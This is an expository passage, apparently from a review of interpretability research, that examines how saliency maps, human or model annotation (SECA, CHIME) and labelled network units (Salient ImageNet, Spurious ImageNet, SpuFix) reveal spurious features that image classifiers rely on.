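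The ratio was around 2 for pictures with the watermark and around 1 for pictures without it, however the network had been trained. Across all networks, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether a network was confounded or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. The maps gave the watermark the most importance in the watermark-free networks, so its unfamiliarity may also have raised the ratio. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all.

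A further experiment reversed the brightness encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures were the same, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the ratio. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks, while Deconvolution and the other LRP variant still gave the watermark extra importance.

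The baseline probably explains part of this reversal. With a baseline of zero, reversing how pixel values are stored changes the baseline from a black picture to a white one. For the same gradient, Integrated Gradients then gives a pale pixel stored as 0.9 nine times the score it would get if stored as 0.1. A user who sees a bright watermark in the saliency map still can't tell whether the network or the baseline made it bright.

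The researchers found similar results with a feature that covers the whole picture. In a collection of 30,000 pictures, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. The AUC of networks trained on these pictures fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer matched the class. Yet with four of the five methods, the importance of lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, for all the networks. Only Deconvolution worked as hoped, giving lightness extra importance in altered pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut.

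Clark and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a bright watermark on a map is a poor guide to whether the network has learned a shortcut, but they don't show that the maps are unrelated to reliance. The watermark-free networks did worse on pictures with watermarks, so the watermark affected their output, and a map that highlights it is not simply wrong. Ignoring the sign of the importance also discards information about whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". The experiments used small convolutional networks and the methods' default settings.

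These results also weaken the saliency map as evidence in the horse-tag case, which Clark and colleagues discuss at length, but they do not affect the evidence from cutting the tag out of images and pasting it in.

### Does saliency on the background mean overfitting?

Many researchers treat a high share of saliency on the background as a sign that a classifier has learned spurious correlations. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. Some training sets showed each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and others showed it in random surroundings. The researchers also varied the camera angle, which gave six training sets of 41,000 pictures.

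They trained three networks on each set and measured the share of positive Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP saliency that fell on the sign. Kernel SHAP estimates each region's contribution by hiding many combinations of regions. These are the results for networks trained on signs seen from the front.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random surroundings | Kernel SHAP, likely surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, likely surroundings |
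|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 81.5% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

Training with likely surroundings usually moved some saliency to the background, as expected, but with Kernel SHAP the effect was less than three percentage points. The choice of network or method often affected the background's share of saliency more. Even the ConvNeXt networks trained with random surroundings had about a third of their Kernel SHAP saliency on the background, although the background could not have helped them classify the sign.

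Sielemann and colleagues suggest that the networks used the background to recognise the sign's outline, since a triangle is easier to identify when compared with its surroundings. Networks trained on signs of a single shape (round, triangular or rectangular) had 3 to 8 percentage points more of their saliency on the sign, which supports this explanation. However, those networks also had only 25 classes to separate instead of 82, which may have contributed to the difference.

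More saliency on the background did not go with poor performance. ConvNeXt-Small trained with likely surroundings was 99.89% accurate in likely surroundings and 99.80% in random ones. The same network trained with random surroundings scored 99.88% and 99.83%. A classifier can therefore work almost perfectly with a large share of its saliency on the background. The task was easy and the correlation weak, however, so these results don't show what the maps would look like if overfitting were severe.

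Saliency maps also may not show differences in how much networks rely on the object. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* measured this reliance more directly by adding noise to the object or to the background. Networks differed greatly in how sensitive they were to the object, but their Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the object to a similar degree.

### The case for saliency maps

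Saliency maps often reveal a visible spurious feature to someone who already suspects it. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps highlighted tags and stripes that the classifier relied on. They advise choosing images that contain the suspected feature and computing the map for the class that goes with it. A radiologist who suspects that a classifier relies on hospital tags can do this in a few minutes.

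Localised features are also easier to recognise on a map than diffuse ones, so maps that fail to reveal blur may still reveal watermarks, date stamps or ear tags. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the bleaker conclusion about unknown features. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting them, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task.

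Clustering the maps with SpRAy helps find unknown features because people don't have to guess what to look for. Delzer and Bender know of no other broadly suitable way to find groups of images that share such a feature, except labelling images by hand. But if a watermark is bright on the map whether or not the classifier has learned to use it, images with the watermark may form a cluster even when the classifier ignores it. Clustering is therefore a good way to find features to test, but is less good for deciding which of them matter.

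### What a positive or a negative map justifies

For a known, visible and localised feature, a saliency map that doesn't highlight it may be more informative than one that does. Suppose an ecologist suspects 100 such features, the classifier relies on ten of them, and the maps highlight nine of those ten as well as 54 of the other 90. The classifier then relies on only nine of the 63 features that the maps highlight (14%), and on one of the 37 that they don't (about 3%). These rates are invented, but the experiments with tags and watermarks suggest that false alarms are common.

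A saliency map that highlights a feature is therefore a reason to test that feature, for example by removing the date stamp and running the picture through the classifier again. The map alone isn't enough to reject the classifier, because the feature might merely stand out in the picture or might help the classifier subtract a disturbance.

A negative map is some evidence that the classifier doesn't rely heavily on a particular feature, if the picture contains that feature and the method has detected similar planted features before. For blur, lighting or a colour cast, a negative map is very little evidence. It also can't rule out reliance on features that nobody thought to look for, because the pictures examined may not contain them.

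## Naming what salient regions show: annotation by people and by models

Testing what a saliency map highlights requires first putting it into words, such as "snow" or "white". A person who looks through hundreds of maps may remember mainly those that fit a first impression. Semantic annotation deals with this by having people write down a word for each highlighted thing, so that a program can count the words across many images.

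*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this kind, SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis). An earlier version appears in Soilis's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (2020). Soilis wanted to answer questions that existing methods could not, such as whether a classifier associates the combination of a white bag and long hair with "female".

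### How SECA works

SECA has five steps. A program first computes saliency maps for a random sample of images, using SmoothGrad. People then draw a box around each recognisable thing in the maps' bright areas, name it in one word, and add its attributes. For a mark on the side of an ambulance, they might enter "cross" and "blue".

In the third step, a program corrects the spelling and merges synonyms. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together, and replaces the words in each cluster with the word nearest the cluster's centre. The fourth step produces a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept. An entry is 1 if an annotator named the concept in a salient part of that image, and 0 if not. "Cross", "orange" and "orange cross" each have a column, so a user can check whether the classifier associates ambulances with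 crosses or with anything orange.

The last step compares each column with the classifier's predicted classes. For example, snow might be salient in 45 of 50 images predicted "fox" and in 5 of 50 predicted "badger".

| | Predicted "fox" | Predicted "badger" |
|---|---|---|
| Snow salient | 45 | 5 |
| Snow not salient | 5 | 45 |

If snow had nothing to do with the prediction, we would expect 25 images in each cell. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts *O* and the expected counts *E*, each divided by the expected count:

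$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}=4\times\frac{20^2}{25}=64$$

For a table of this size, any value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. Chi-square grows with the number of images, however, so SECA ranks the significant concepts by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one):

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n(m-1)}}=\sqrt{\frac{64}{100\times 1}}=0.8$$

Here *n* is the number of images and *m* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

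V has no sign, so it would also be 0.8 if snow were associated with badgers instead of foxes. V also depends on how common a concept is. If snow were salient in 25 of the 50 fox images and in no badger images, the classifier would have predicted fox for every image with salient snow, but V would be only 0.58.

### Combinations of concepts

A classifier may respond to a combination of concepts or to the absence of one. SECA therefore adds a NOT column for each significant concept, with the 0s and 1s swapped, and an AND column for each pair of significant concepts. A NOT column has the same V as the original column, but it is useful in combinations. In a test with ambulances and moving vans, stripes generally indicated an ambulance, but stripes without a flashing light were associated with "van" (V = 0.44).

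The program builds AND columns only from concepts that are significant by themselves, so it could miss a pair of concepts that are informative only together. A user who suspects such a pair can query it directly.

For longer combinations, SECA uses association rule mining, which searches the table for sets of concepts that often occur together with a predicted class. It ranks the rules by lift, which is the share of images containing the combination that receive the prediction, divided by the share of all images that receive it. In the fox example, 90% of images with salient snow are predicted foxes, compared with 50% of all images, so the lift is 1.8. Lift doesn't measure how common a combination is, so users also set a minimum frequency. In a test with fish, the rule with the highest lift combined a tench's head, body and fin, but it appeared only when the minimum was below 20% of images.

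SECA can also fit a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the concepts. One branch for pedestrians predicted "male" with 96% accuracy if the salient areas contained nothing long or black and no ear, road or background, but it applied to only 25 of 300 images. With 78 concepts and 300 images, a tree easily fits chance patterns, and Balayn and colleagues recommend using only its first levels.

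### Tests with planted text

To test SECA, the researchers added text to photographs of pedestrians and trained networks to classify the people as male or female. In two of the four tests, only the combination of two text features indicated the label. For example, women's pictures had either a white date or a yellow date and time, while men's had either a yellow date or a white date and time.

| Text on women's pictures | Text on men's pictures | Highest-ranked concepts | V |
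|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Date and time | Hour, minute | 0.93 |
| White date | Yellow date | Yellow year | 0.96 |
| Date, or date and time with a city | Date and time, or date with a city | No city and no minute | 0.50 |
| White date, or yellow date and time | Yellow date, or white date and time | Yellow hour, yellow minute | 0.60 |

SECA found the planted cue in all four cases. The lower values for the last two are no sign of failure. If each version of the text appeared on half of a class's pictures, even a perfect match would have a V of only 0.58, as with the 25 snowy foxes. (The measured 0.60 is slightly higher, presumably because the sample was not split exactly in half.)

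The researchers annotated the 300 images per task themselves, to keep the ambiguity of crowd work out of the results. This made the tests easier than real use, because they knew what they had planted. An annotator who did not know might have typed "text" or "numbers" where they typed "minute".

Their check that the networks relied on the text was also weak. They took training accuracy close to 100% as a sign that the networks had learned the cue, but a large network can reach that accuracy by memorising its training images. Adebayo and colleagues used a better check, adding their tags to other images and counting how many the network then classified differently.

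Some concepts passed the significance test only because they were near the text. "Coat" had a V of 0.19 in the test with city names, because coats were often next to the writing, and annotators had named them in 13% of women's images and 2% of men's. All the apparently irrelevant concepts in these tests had a V below 0.2, so the researchers reported only concepts above that level.

Some threshold of this kind is necessary because, with 300 images and two classes, a V of just over 0.11 is significant at the 5% level, and about four of 78 unrelated concepts would pass that test by chance. But a threshold of 0.2 can miss a rare shortcut. A source tag that is salient in 3 of 50 fox images and in no badger images has a V of only 0.18, even if it determines the prediction every time it appears.

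### Body orientation and fish

In another test, the researchers selected the training photographs so that all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away, without planting anything in the images. The top concepts for "female" were then hair and black hair, and those for "male" included neck, cheek and jaw. Without this selection, the top concepts were long hair and short hair. The annotations therefore reflected the change in the training data in terms a developer could act on.

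The fish test compared two versions of a network on photographs of tench, great white sharks and lobsters. One version was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other was trained further on these three classes alone. The background is a good cue for these classes because sharks are almost always in the sea, lobsters are often on plates, and anglers hold up their tench in front of grass or trees. Balayn and colleagues report that the second version relied on these backgrounds and the first did not.

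Their own figures support a weaker claim. Grass (V = 0.58), trees (0.47) and human faces (0.65) appear only in the published list for the second version. But water had a V of about 0.6 for the first version and 0.7 for the second. White plates had 0.31 for the first, and plates had 0.35 for the second. The additional training seems to have strengthened an existing association with water. Nobody replaced the water to test how much either version relied on it.

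The level of detail in the annotations also affects the ranking. With separate columns for fins, heads and bodies, shark concepts had values of about 0.65 or less, below the background's 0.74. Combining them into one "shark" column raised the value to 0.83. Depending on which columns were used, a developer could conclude that the network relied mainly on the background or mainly on the shark.

### Comparison with ACE

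The researchers compared SECA with ACE, an automatic method that cuts images into segments, groups the segments that produce similar responses inside the network, and tests each group's importance. ACE outputs unnamed sets of ten image patches. The researchers counted a set only if they could recognise the same concept in at least five of its patches.

Most of the recognisable sets showed colours. One set for vehicles contained light grey car sides, sky and road. For "female", ACE produced a set showing grey pavement, but grey was salient in 59% of images of women and 68% of images of men, so it did little to separate the classes. SECA gave more detail, such as "blue light" for ambulances and "green grass" for tench.

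This is an advantage for anyone correcting a dataset, since it is easier to collect tench photographs without grass than without green. The comparison is not fair to ACE, however, because ACE needs no annotators and SECA's inventors judged ACE's patches.

### A high V without reliance

Suppose a classifier uses only the animal's coat and classifies every image correctly, and 45 of 50 foxes and 5 of 50 badgers stand on snow. If the saliency maps highlight snow whenever it is present, because it is bright, SECA will produce the same table as above, with a V of 0.8. The table shows how strongly a salient concept is associated with a prediction. Unless the maps highlight what the classifier uses, that association is not evidence that the classifier relies on the concept.

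The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. None of SECA's planted-text tests included a network that ignored the text, so they do not measure false alarms. The fish test comes closer to measuring them because it used two networks on the same three classes. It found a strong association with water for both networks.

A useful control would be to annotate everything in the images, including the parts that are not salient. If snow is present in 90% of the images predicted to be foxes and salient in 90% of them, the saliency maps add nothing to a simple count of the images that contain snow. Annotating whole images takes more work, which is one reason SECA limits annotation to salient areas.

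Omissions in the maps carry over too, since a feature they miss never gets a column. Features that people can't name from looking at a picture, such as traces of JPEG compression, don't get one either.

### How many images, and how much work

To find out how many images SECA needs, the researchers annotated 800 per task, treated the results from 400 as the reference, and drew samples of different sizes from the rest. About 100 images were enough to recover the concepts with a V above 0.4. With 200 images, they recovered at least 90% of the concepts above 0.2, and with 300 nearly all of them. The average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300. These figures measure the stability of the results, not their accuracy, since a mistake in the maps would affect both halves of the data.

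The tasks also had only two or three classes, so 300 images meant 150 or 100 per class. If the number of annotated maps needed grew in proportion to the number of classes, which nobody tested here, a wildlife classifier with 50 species would need at least 5,000.

The researchers then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task contained ten images and took 28 minutes on average. Three people did each task, so 300 images take 42 hours of work. Workers who finished in under 15 minutes mostly gave one or two simple annotations per image, while the others averaged 2.8. Few workers marked all of the salient areas, so each image needed several people.

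The table compares the crowd's results for the fish task with the researchers' own. Precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that matched one of the researchers', and recall is the share of the researchers' concepts that the crowd also found.

| Detail of the researchers' annotations | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine ("tomato", "pavement") | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
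| Medium ("food", "nature") | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse ("background") | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Balayn and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid" where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce". The workers did find water, grass, trees, body parts and plates, and sometimes used more precise words than the researchers, such as "dorsal fin". The researchers conclude that the workers' results were about as correct as their own.

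That is reasonable for the main backgrounds, but an average error of 0.18 is almost as large as the threshold for reporting a concept. Splitting one concept between several words is also a problem, because each word gets its own column and a lower V. Merging words automatically can combine different concepts. The program grouped a lobster's antenna with words for network equipment because it processed each word without its context.

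*Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models* (Zeng, 2021) adapted SECA's annotation task for birdwatchers with little or no expertise, who would learn to identify birds as they worked. Participants' annotations were more than 93% correct on average, and the most common answer to each task was always correct. This suggests that a wildlife project could use volunteers and take their most common answer.

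Annotators who can see the whole photograph may name its subject and overlook the highlighted part. In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who writes "soccer field" when only a patch of grass is highlighted. They propose a game that hides the rest of the picture. Players guess the class from the visible part, uncover more if they need to, and then type the features that helped them. A label loses points for each piece the player uncovered, and it counts for only a quarter if everyone who gave it guessed wrongly. The game should produce words that fit the region better, but it rewards features that help people recognise the class, and a classifier may be using something else in the same region.

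### CHIME: estimating causes from the same kind of table

*CHIME* (Biswas, 2020), another Delft thesis, tries to identify causes, not just associations, without editing any images. (The year on its cover must be a mistake, since the thesis cites SECA and several works from 2022.) Annotators name the object in each salient area and its colour and shape. CHIME then draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It either uses a fixed template, in which objects affect the prediction both directly and through their colours and shapes, or infers the arrows from the data with a causal discovery algorithm.

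The graph determines which other concepts to hold constant. Suppose a classifier relies on bare trees and ignores snow, but the two often appear together.

| | Images with salient snow | Images without | Predicted "fox" in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare trees | 40 | 10 | 90% |
| No bare trees | 10 | 40 | 10% |

Overall, the classifier predicts "fox" for 74% of the images with snow and 26% of those without, a difference of 48 percentage points. Among images with bare trees, however, snow makes no difference, and the same is true among those without them. CHIME averages such differences over the groups:

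$$\text{effect of }X=\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=1,Z]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=0,Z]\big]$$

In the example, *X* is snow, *Z* is bare trees and *Y* is 1 if the prediction is "fox". The estimated effect of snow is zero, which is correct. If the annotators had not recorded the trees, the estimate would have stayed at 48 points.

Biswas paid 60 people £9 an hour to annotate images. The 58 who finished made 565 annotations of 275 images, with each image annotated by one person. At that wage, SECA's 42 hours of work would cost about £380 before fees. The test networks had learned to classify teaspoons, fish slices and dinner cutlery from pictures in which each class usually had its own background colour. With the template and one network, Inception V3, the five strongest concepts correctly included yellow for teaspoons and black for cutlery. For fish slices, they included blue, which came from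 a few deliberately unusual pictures, but not olive, the planted colour. In a second network trained on silhouettes, the method did not find the planted shapes.

Some of CHIME's estimates can't be right. The estimated effect of "dog" on "mantis" was 1.27, but if a prediction counts as 1 or 0, no concept can change its probability by more than 1. CHIME estimates effects by linear regression, which can give values above that limit.

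Biswas also searched the web for pictures of each class's five strongest concepts and ran them through the networks. With the template, the networks assigned 38% of the pictures to the expected class, and ranked that class first or second for 72%. With the discovery algorithm, the figures were 35% and 69%. Guessing among three classes would give 33% and 67%, though Biswas considers the results satisfactory. Biswas then tested whether pictures of the strongest concepts produced the expected class more often than pictures of the weakest, as they should. They did in 37.5% to 57% of cases, depending on the network and graph. Noisy search results may partly explain this, since a search for "colour green" returned charts with many colours.

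The method also depends on assumptions that images easily violate. Biswas points out that removing a rectangular shape would probably remove the object too, and that "green" means different shades to different annotators. The method also assumes that effects are linear and that the annotations include everything relevant. One inferred graph had arrows from the shapes "round" and "rectangular" to the colour green. CHIME is an interesting way to generate hypotheses, but its results give little reason to trust the effects it estimates. The thesis suggests future randomised trials that insert an object into some pictures and not others.

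### From people's words to a model's

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues argued that the annotation step could not be automated. They had tried DeepLabv3, a program that divides an image into labelled regions. It marked an ambulance as a single region and labelled it a bus, with no separate labels for the stripes or the flashing light.

Automatic concept extraction has since improved. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, presents a successor to ACE that extracts only the parts of an image to which the network responds strongly. The method groups similar patches, discards incoherent groups and merges near-duplicates, leaving between 4 and 12 concepts per class. Bianchi and colleagues report that people found these concepts easier to understand than those from earlier methods. The output is still a set of image patches,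 so someone has to look at them and name what they have in common.

Bias-to-Text, which Kim, Mo and colleagues introduced in 2023, automatically generates words to describe a classifier's errors instead of its salient regions. A captioning model describes the misclassified images, and a program extracts common keywords from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword by how much better it fits the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. If a classifier often mislabels foxes on grass, "grass" should score highly. In ImageNet, the method revealed an association between bees and flowers that its developers had not known about.

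This method needs no saliency maps or annotators, so errors in the maps cannot affect it. But it needs labelled images that the classifier gets wrong. If every fox in the test set stands on snow, a classifier that identifies foxes by snow makes no mistakes on them, so there are no captions of misclassified foxes to show that it fails on grass. A keyword that fits the errors may also merely occur alongside their cause, as the coats did with the planted text.

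Current vision-language models can describe a cropped region in a phrase, so they, as well as people, could supply the words for SECA's table. It is harder to establish whether their words are good enough. A model may make the "soccer field" mistake if it receives the whole photograph. It also has its own associations, and could name a blurred shape on a beach "crab" for the same reason that CLIP misclassified spiders on beaches. If the classifier under test learned from similar web images, both models may share a bias that a human annotator would notice.

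Repeating the planted-text tests with a model in place of the researchers could measure this directly, provided that the model was not given the planted text in advance. A public dataset could also be used. *Biased bird image dataset for the evaluation of explainability methods* (Balayn, 2023) contains photographs of ten bird species, selected so that particular classes have particular biases, along with one classifier's saliency maps and people's annotations of those maps at several levels of detail. A developer could have a vision-language model name the same regions and compare its answers with the human annotations. Agreement would show that the model can replace the annotators, but not that the classifier relies on the features they both named.

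## Labelling a classifier's internal features: the ImageNet studies

An internal feature, such as one unit in a network's last layer before the class scores, produces an output for every image, so a person can label the feature once instead of describing a saliency map for each image. If a person looks at the five images in which a unit responds most strongly and decides that it responds to snow, a program can use the unit's output to find snow in thousands of others. This has let researchers search all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features. The labels are useful only if the unit responds to the same thing in the other images and ordinary classifiers also rely on that thing.

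### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi labelled units of the robustly trained ResNet-50 described earlier. To avoid examining all 2,048 units for every class, they ranked them by their average contribution to the class score. In the notation of the class score formula, the importance of unit *j* for class *k* is

$$I_{kj}=w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j$$

where the last term is the unit's average output over the training images that the network assigns to class *k*. If a snow unit has an average output of 2 on "fox" images and a weight of 0.5 for "fox", its importance is 1. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important units for each class. An earlier method had looked for units whose output was associated with the network's mistakes, but that would miss a spurious feature that gave the right answer on every available image.

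Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five images to which the unit responded most strongly, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also saw a "feature attack" for each image, a version altered to increase the unit's output. The altered version helps show what the unit responds to when a heatmap covers two things. In one case the heatmap covered a cougar and some wires, and the alteration amplified the wires. After reading a definition of the class, the workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the unit counted as spurious for that class.

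The workers judged 160 of 1,160 units to be spurious, with a unit counted once for each class in which it appeared. These were spread over 93 of the 232 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious. Spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so looking at more than five units per class would probably have revealed more spurious ones.

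Singla and Feizi had selected classes on which networks did especially well or badly. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes. The share of spurious units hardly changed, with 630 spurious cases among 5,000, spread across 357 classes.

Each label applies to one unit and one class, so a unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". Some labels were decided by a margin of one vote. For one unit of the Alpine ibex class, three workers thought it responded to the mountain or background, and two thought it responded to the animal.

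### Do the labels hold for other images?

To check the label of each spurious unit, Singla and Feizi ranked the class's training images by how strongly the unit responded and took the top 65, about 5% of the class. They showed workers the first five and last five of these and asked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same thing. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 units (95%). Wang and colleagues repeated the check with the top 260 images, 20% of each class, and required at least four of five workers to agree. The labels passed in 4,763 of the 5,000 cases (95%).

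This is good evidence that five images are enough to find many more with the same feature. It does not show what the unit responds to in the other 80% of the class, where its output is weaker. It also does not show that the workers named the feature correctly, since a unit that responded to any white surface could highlight snow just as consistently.

### Adding noise to core and spurious regions

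The labels describe units of one unusual network, so Singla and Feizi needed another test to find out whether ordinary networks rely on the same features. They used the heatmaps as masks and added random noise to the highlighted region:

$$x'_p=x_p+\sigma\,m_p\,z_p$$

Here m<sub>p</sub> is the heatmap's value at pixel *p* (from 0 to 1), z<sub>p</sub> is a random number, and σ sets the amount of noise. At σ = 0.25 a person can still recognise everything in the picture.

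A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the images of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core features, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did. This criterion is lenient because a class can meet it by comparing the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one. Across all the classes, four standard networks lost on average about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

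Adding noise to the water shows that the network's output depends on that part of the picture. However, the noise also adds an unfamiliar texture, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, later noted that the results were also sensitive to the amount of noise, and that some networks tolerate noise better because their training included noisy images, which makes comparisons between networks unreliable.

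*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* deals with part of this problem by correcting for each network's general tolerance of noise. It also replaces heatmaps with outlines drawn by people, on about 26,000 ImageNet pictures grouped into ten classes such as "bird" and "truck". Let a<sub>fg</sub> be the accuracy with noise on the object, a<sub>bg</sub> the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average. The relative foreground sensitivity is

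$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for that average. If a network is 80% accurate with a noisy background and 60% accurate with a noisy object, the average is 70%. The gap could then be at most 60 points, so the RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A negative value means that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

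Adversarially trained ResNets, the kind that Singla and Feizi used to find their features, had the lowest RFS of any group of networks, far below that of standard ResNets. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to adversarial distortions. Networks trained by comparing images with each other or with captions also had lower RFS than their standard counterparts. All the networks were more than 90% accurate on clean images, so differences in accuracy can't explain much of these gaps.

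The robust network has the units that people can most easily recognise, but it also seems to rely unusually heavily on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage when searching for spurious features, because the network's units are more likely to leave out core features than spurious ones. But other networks may not rely on a spurious feature found this way, so researchers still have to test them for it.

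### Neural principal components

Neuhaus and colleagues object that the noise test does not show whether a spurious feature is "harmful" in the sense described earlier. An ordinary classifier might use water as weak evidence for "drake" and never mistake an empty pond for a drake. They therefore searched for features that could, on their own, make a classifier predict a class.

They also labelled combinations of units. The contribution of unit *j* to the score of class *k* is ψ<sub>j</sub>(x) = w<sub>kj</sub>φ<sub>j</sub>(x). Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these contributions vary most across the training images of the class. Each direction is a list of numbers *v*, one per unit, with squares that add up to 1, and the directions are at right angles to each other. The contribution of component *l* to the class score is

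$$\alpha_l(x)=\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\sum_j v_{lj}\big(\psi_j(x)-\bar\psi_j\big)$$

where the bar marks an average over the class. Adding up all the components gives the class score, apart from a constant.

Suppose two units respond to snow. Each adds 1 point more than its average to the fox score on snow and 1 point less on grass. The main direction gives both units the same value, 1/√2. The component contributes √2 × √2 = 2 points on snow and −2 on grass, so a person can label the two units together.

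Ranking features by variation can also reveal features that a ranking by average contribution misses. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. If the feeder added 3 points to the score in those images and nothing in the others, its average contribution would be 0.45, less than that of a core feature that added 1 point in every image. But the variance of its contribution would be 3² × 0.15 × 0.85 = 1.15, while the core feature's would be zero. In Singla and Feizi's robust network, the top five units for "hummingbird" did not reveal the feeder.

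Single units can also duplicate each other. For "badger", three of the top five units in that network had the same five strongest images. For "groom", four of the five had very similar images, yet the workers labelled three of them spurious and one core.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation in their own robust network. For each component, a program altered the pixels of a plain grey picture to increase that component's contribution. The researchers kept the ten components whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. A component counted as spurious if its generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, its five strongest training images consistently showed the same thing, and Grad-CAM highlighted mainly that thing.

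One machine-learning researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and found 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and removed 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

### Photographs of the spurious feature alone

To test these features without noise or masks, Neuhaus and colleagues assembled Spurious ImageNet, a set of real photographs that show the spurious feature without the object. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, including photographs of graffiti for the freight car class and of eucalyptus for the koala class. They sorted about nine million photographs from a public collection by α<sub>l</sub>, and two people confirmed that each selected photograph contained the feature but not the object.

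In some cases the feature led classifiers to the wrong label even though the image showed an object from another ImageNet class. Classifiers labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird". They also labelled many fountains "fireboat", because jets of water are more common in the training pictures of fireboats than in those of fountains.

Spurious ImageNet can't be used to estimate how often classifiers make these mistakes in general, because Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers assigned it to the wrong class. They mainly report an AUC, which here is the probability that a classifier gives a higher class probability to a test image of the class than to a photograph of the spurious feature alone. A classifier that ignored the feature should score close to 1. The results below are averages over the 100 classes, before and after a correction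 called SpuFix.

| Network | Training data | AUC before | AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger version of ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Training on the larger version of ImageNet helped, probably in part because that version has separate classes for things like flags and bird feeders. Training a network to distinguish flags from flagpoles encourages it to learn features of the pole. But some classes, including "flagpole", still had values close to 0.5 in networks trained this way and then adapted to the usual 1,000 classes.

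A classifier can also have a high AUC and still make many wrong predictions, because AUC only compares probabilities. For "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, ConvNeXt-L trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.93, but it classified more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting alone as "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). For "puck", the figure was 100%. The puck in an ice hockey photograph is tiny or out of sight, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network had never learned what a puck looks like.

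A small check avoids the selection problem by using photographs chosen without any classifier, ten each of bird feeders, buildings by canals and American flags. The robust ResNet-50 labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". These 21 of 30 photographs are direct evidence that the features alone can lead the network to predict the class. However, the check covers only three features, and the network is much less accurate than current ones.

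### What SpuFix removes

SpuFix corrects a classifier without retraining it. It subtracts a spurious component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x)=f_k(x)-\sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),0\}$$

where S<sub>k</sub> is the set of spurious components of class *k*. To apply it to another network, a program finds the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with α<sub>l</sub> over the training images of the class. Nobody has to label anything again.

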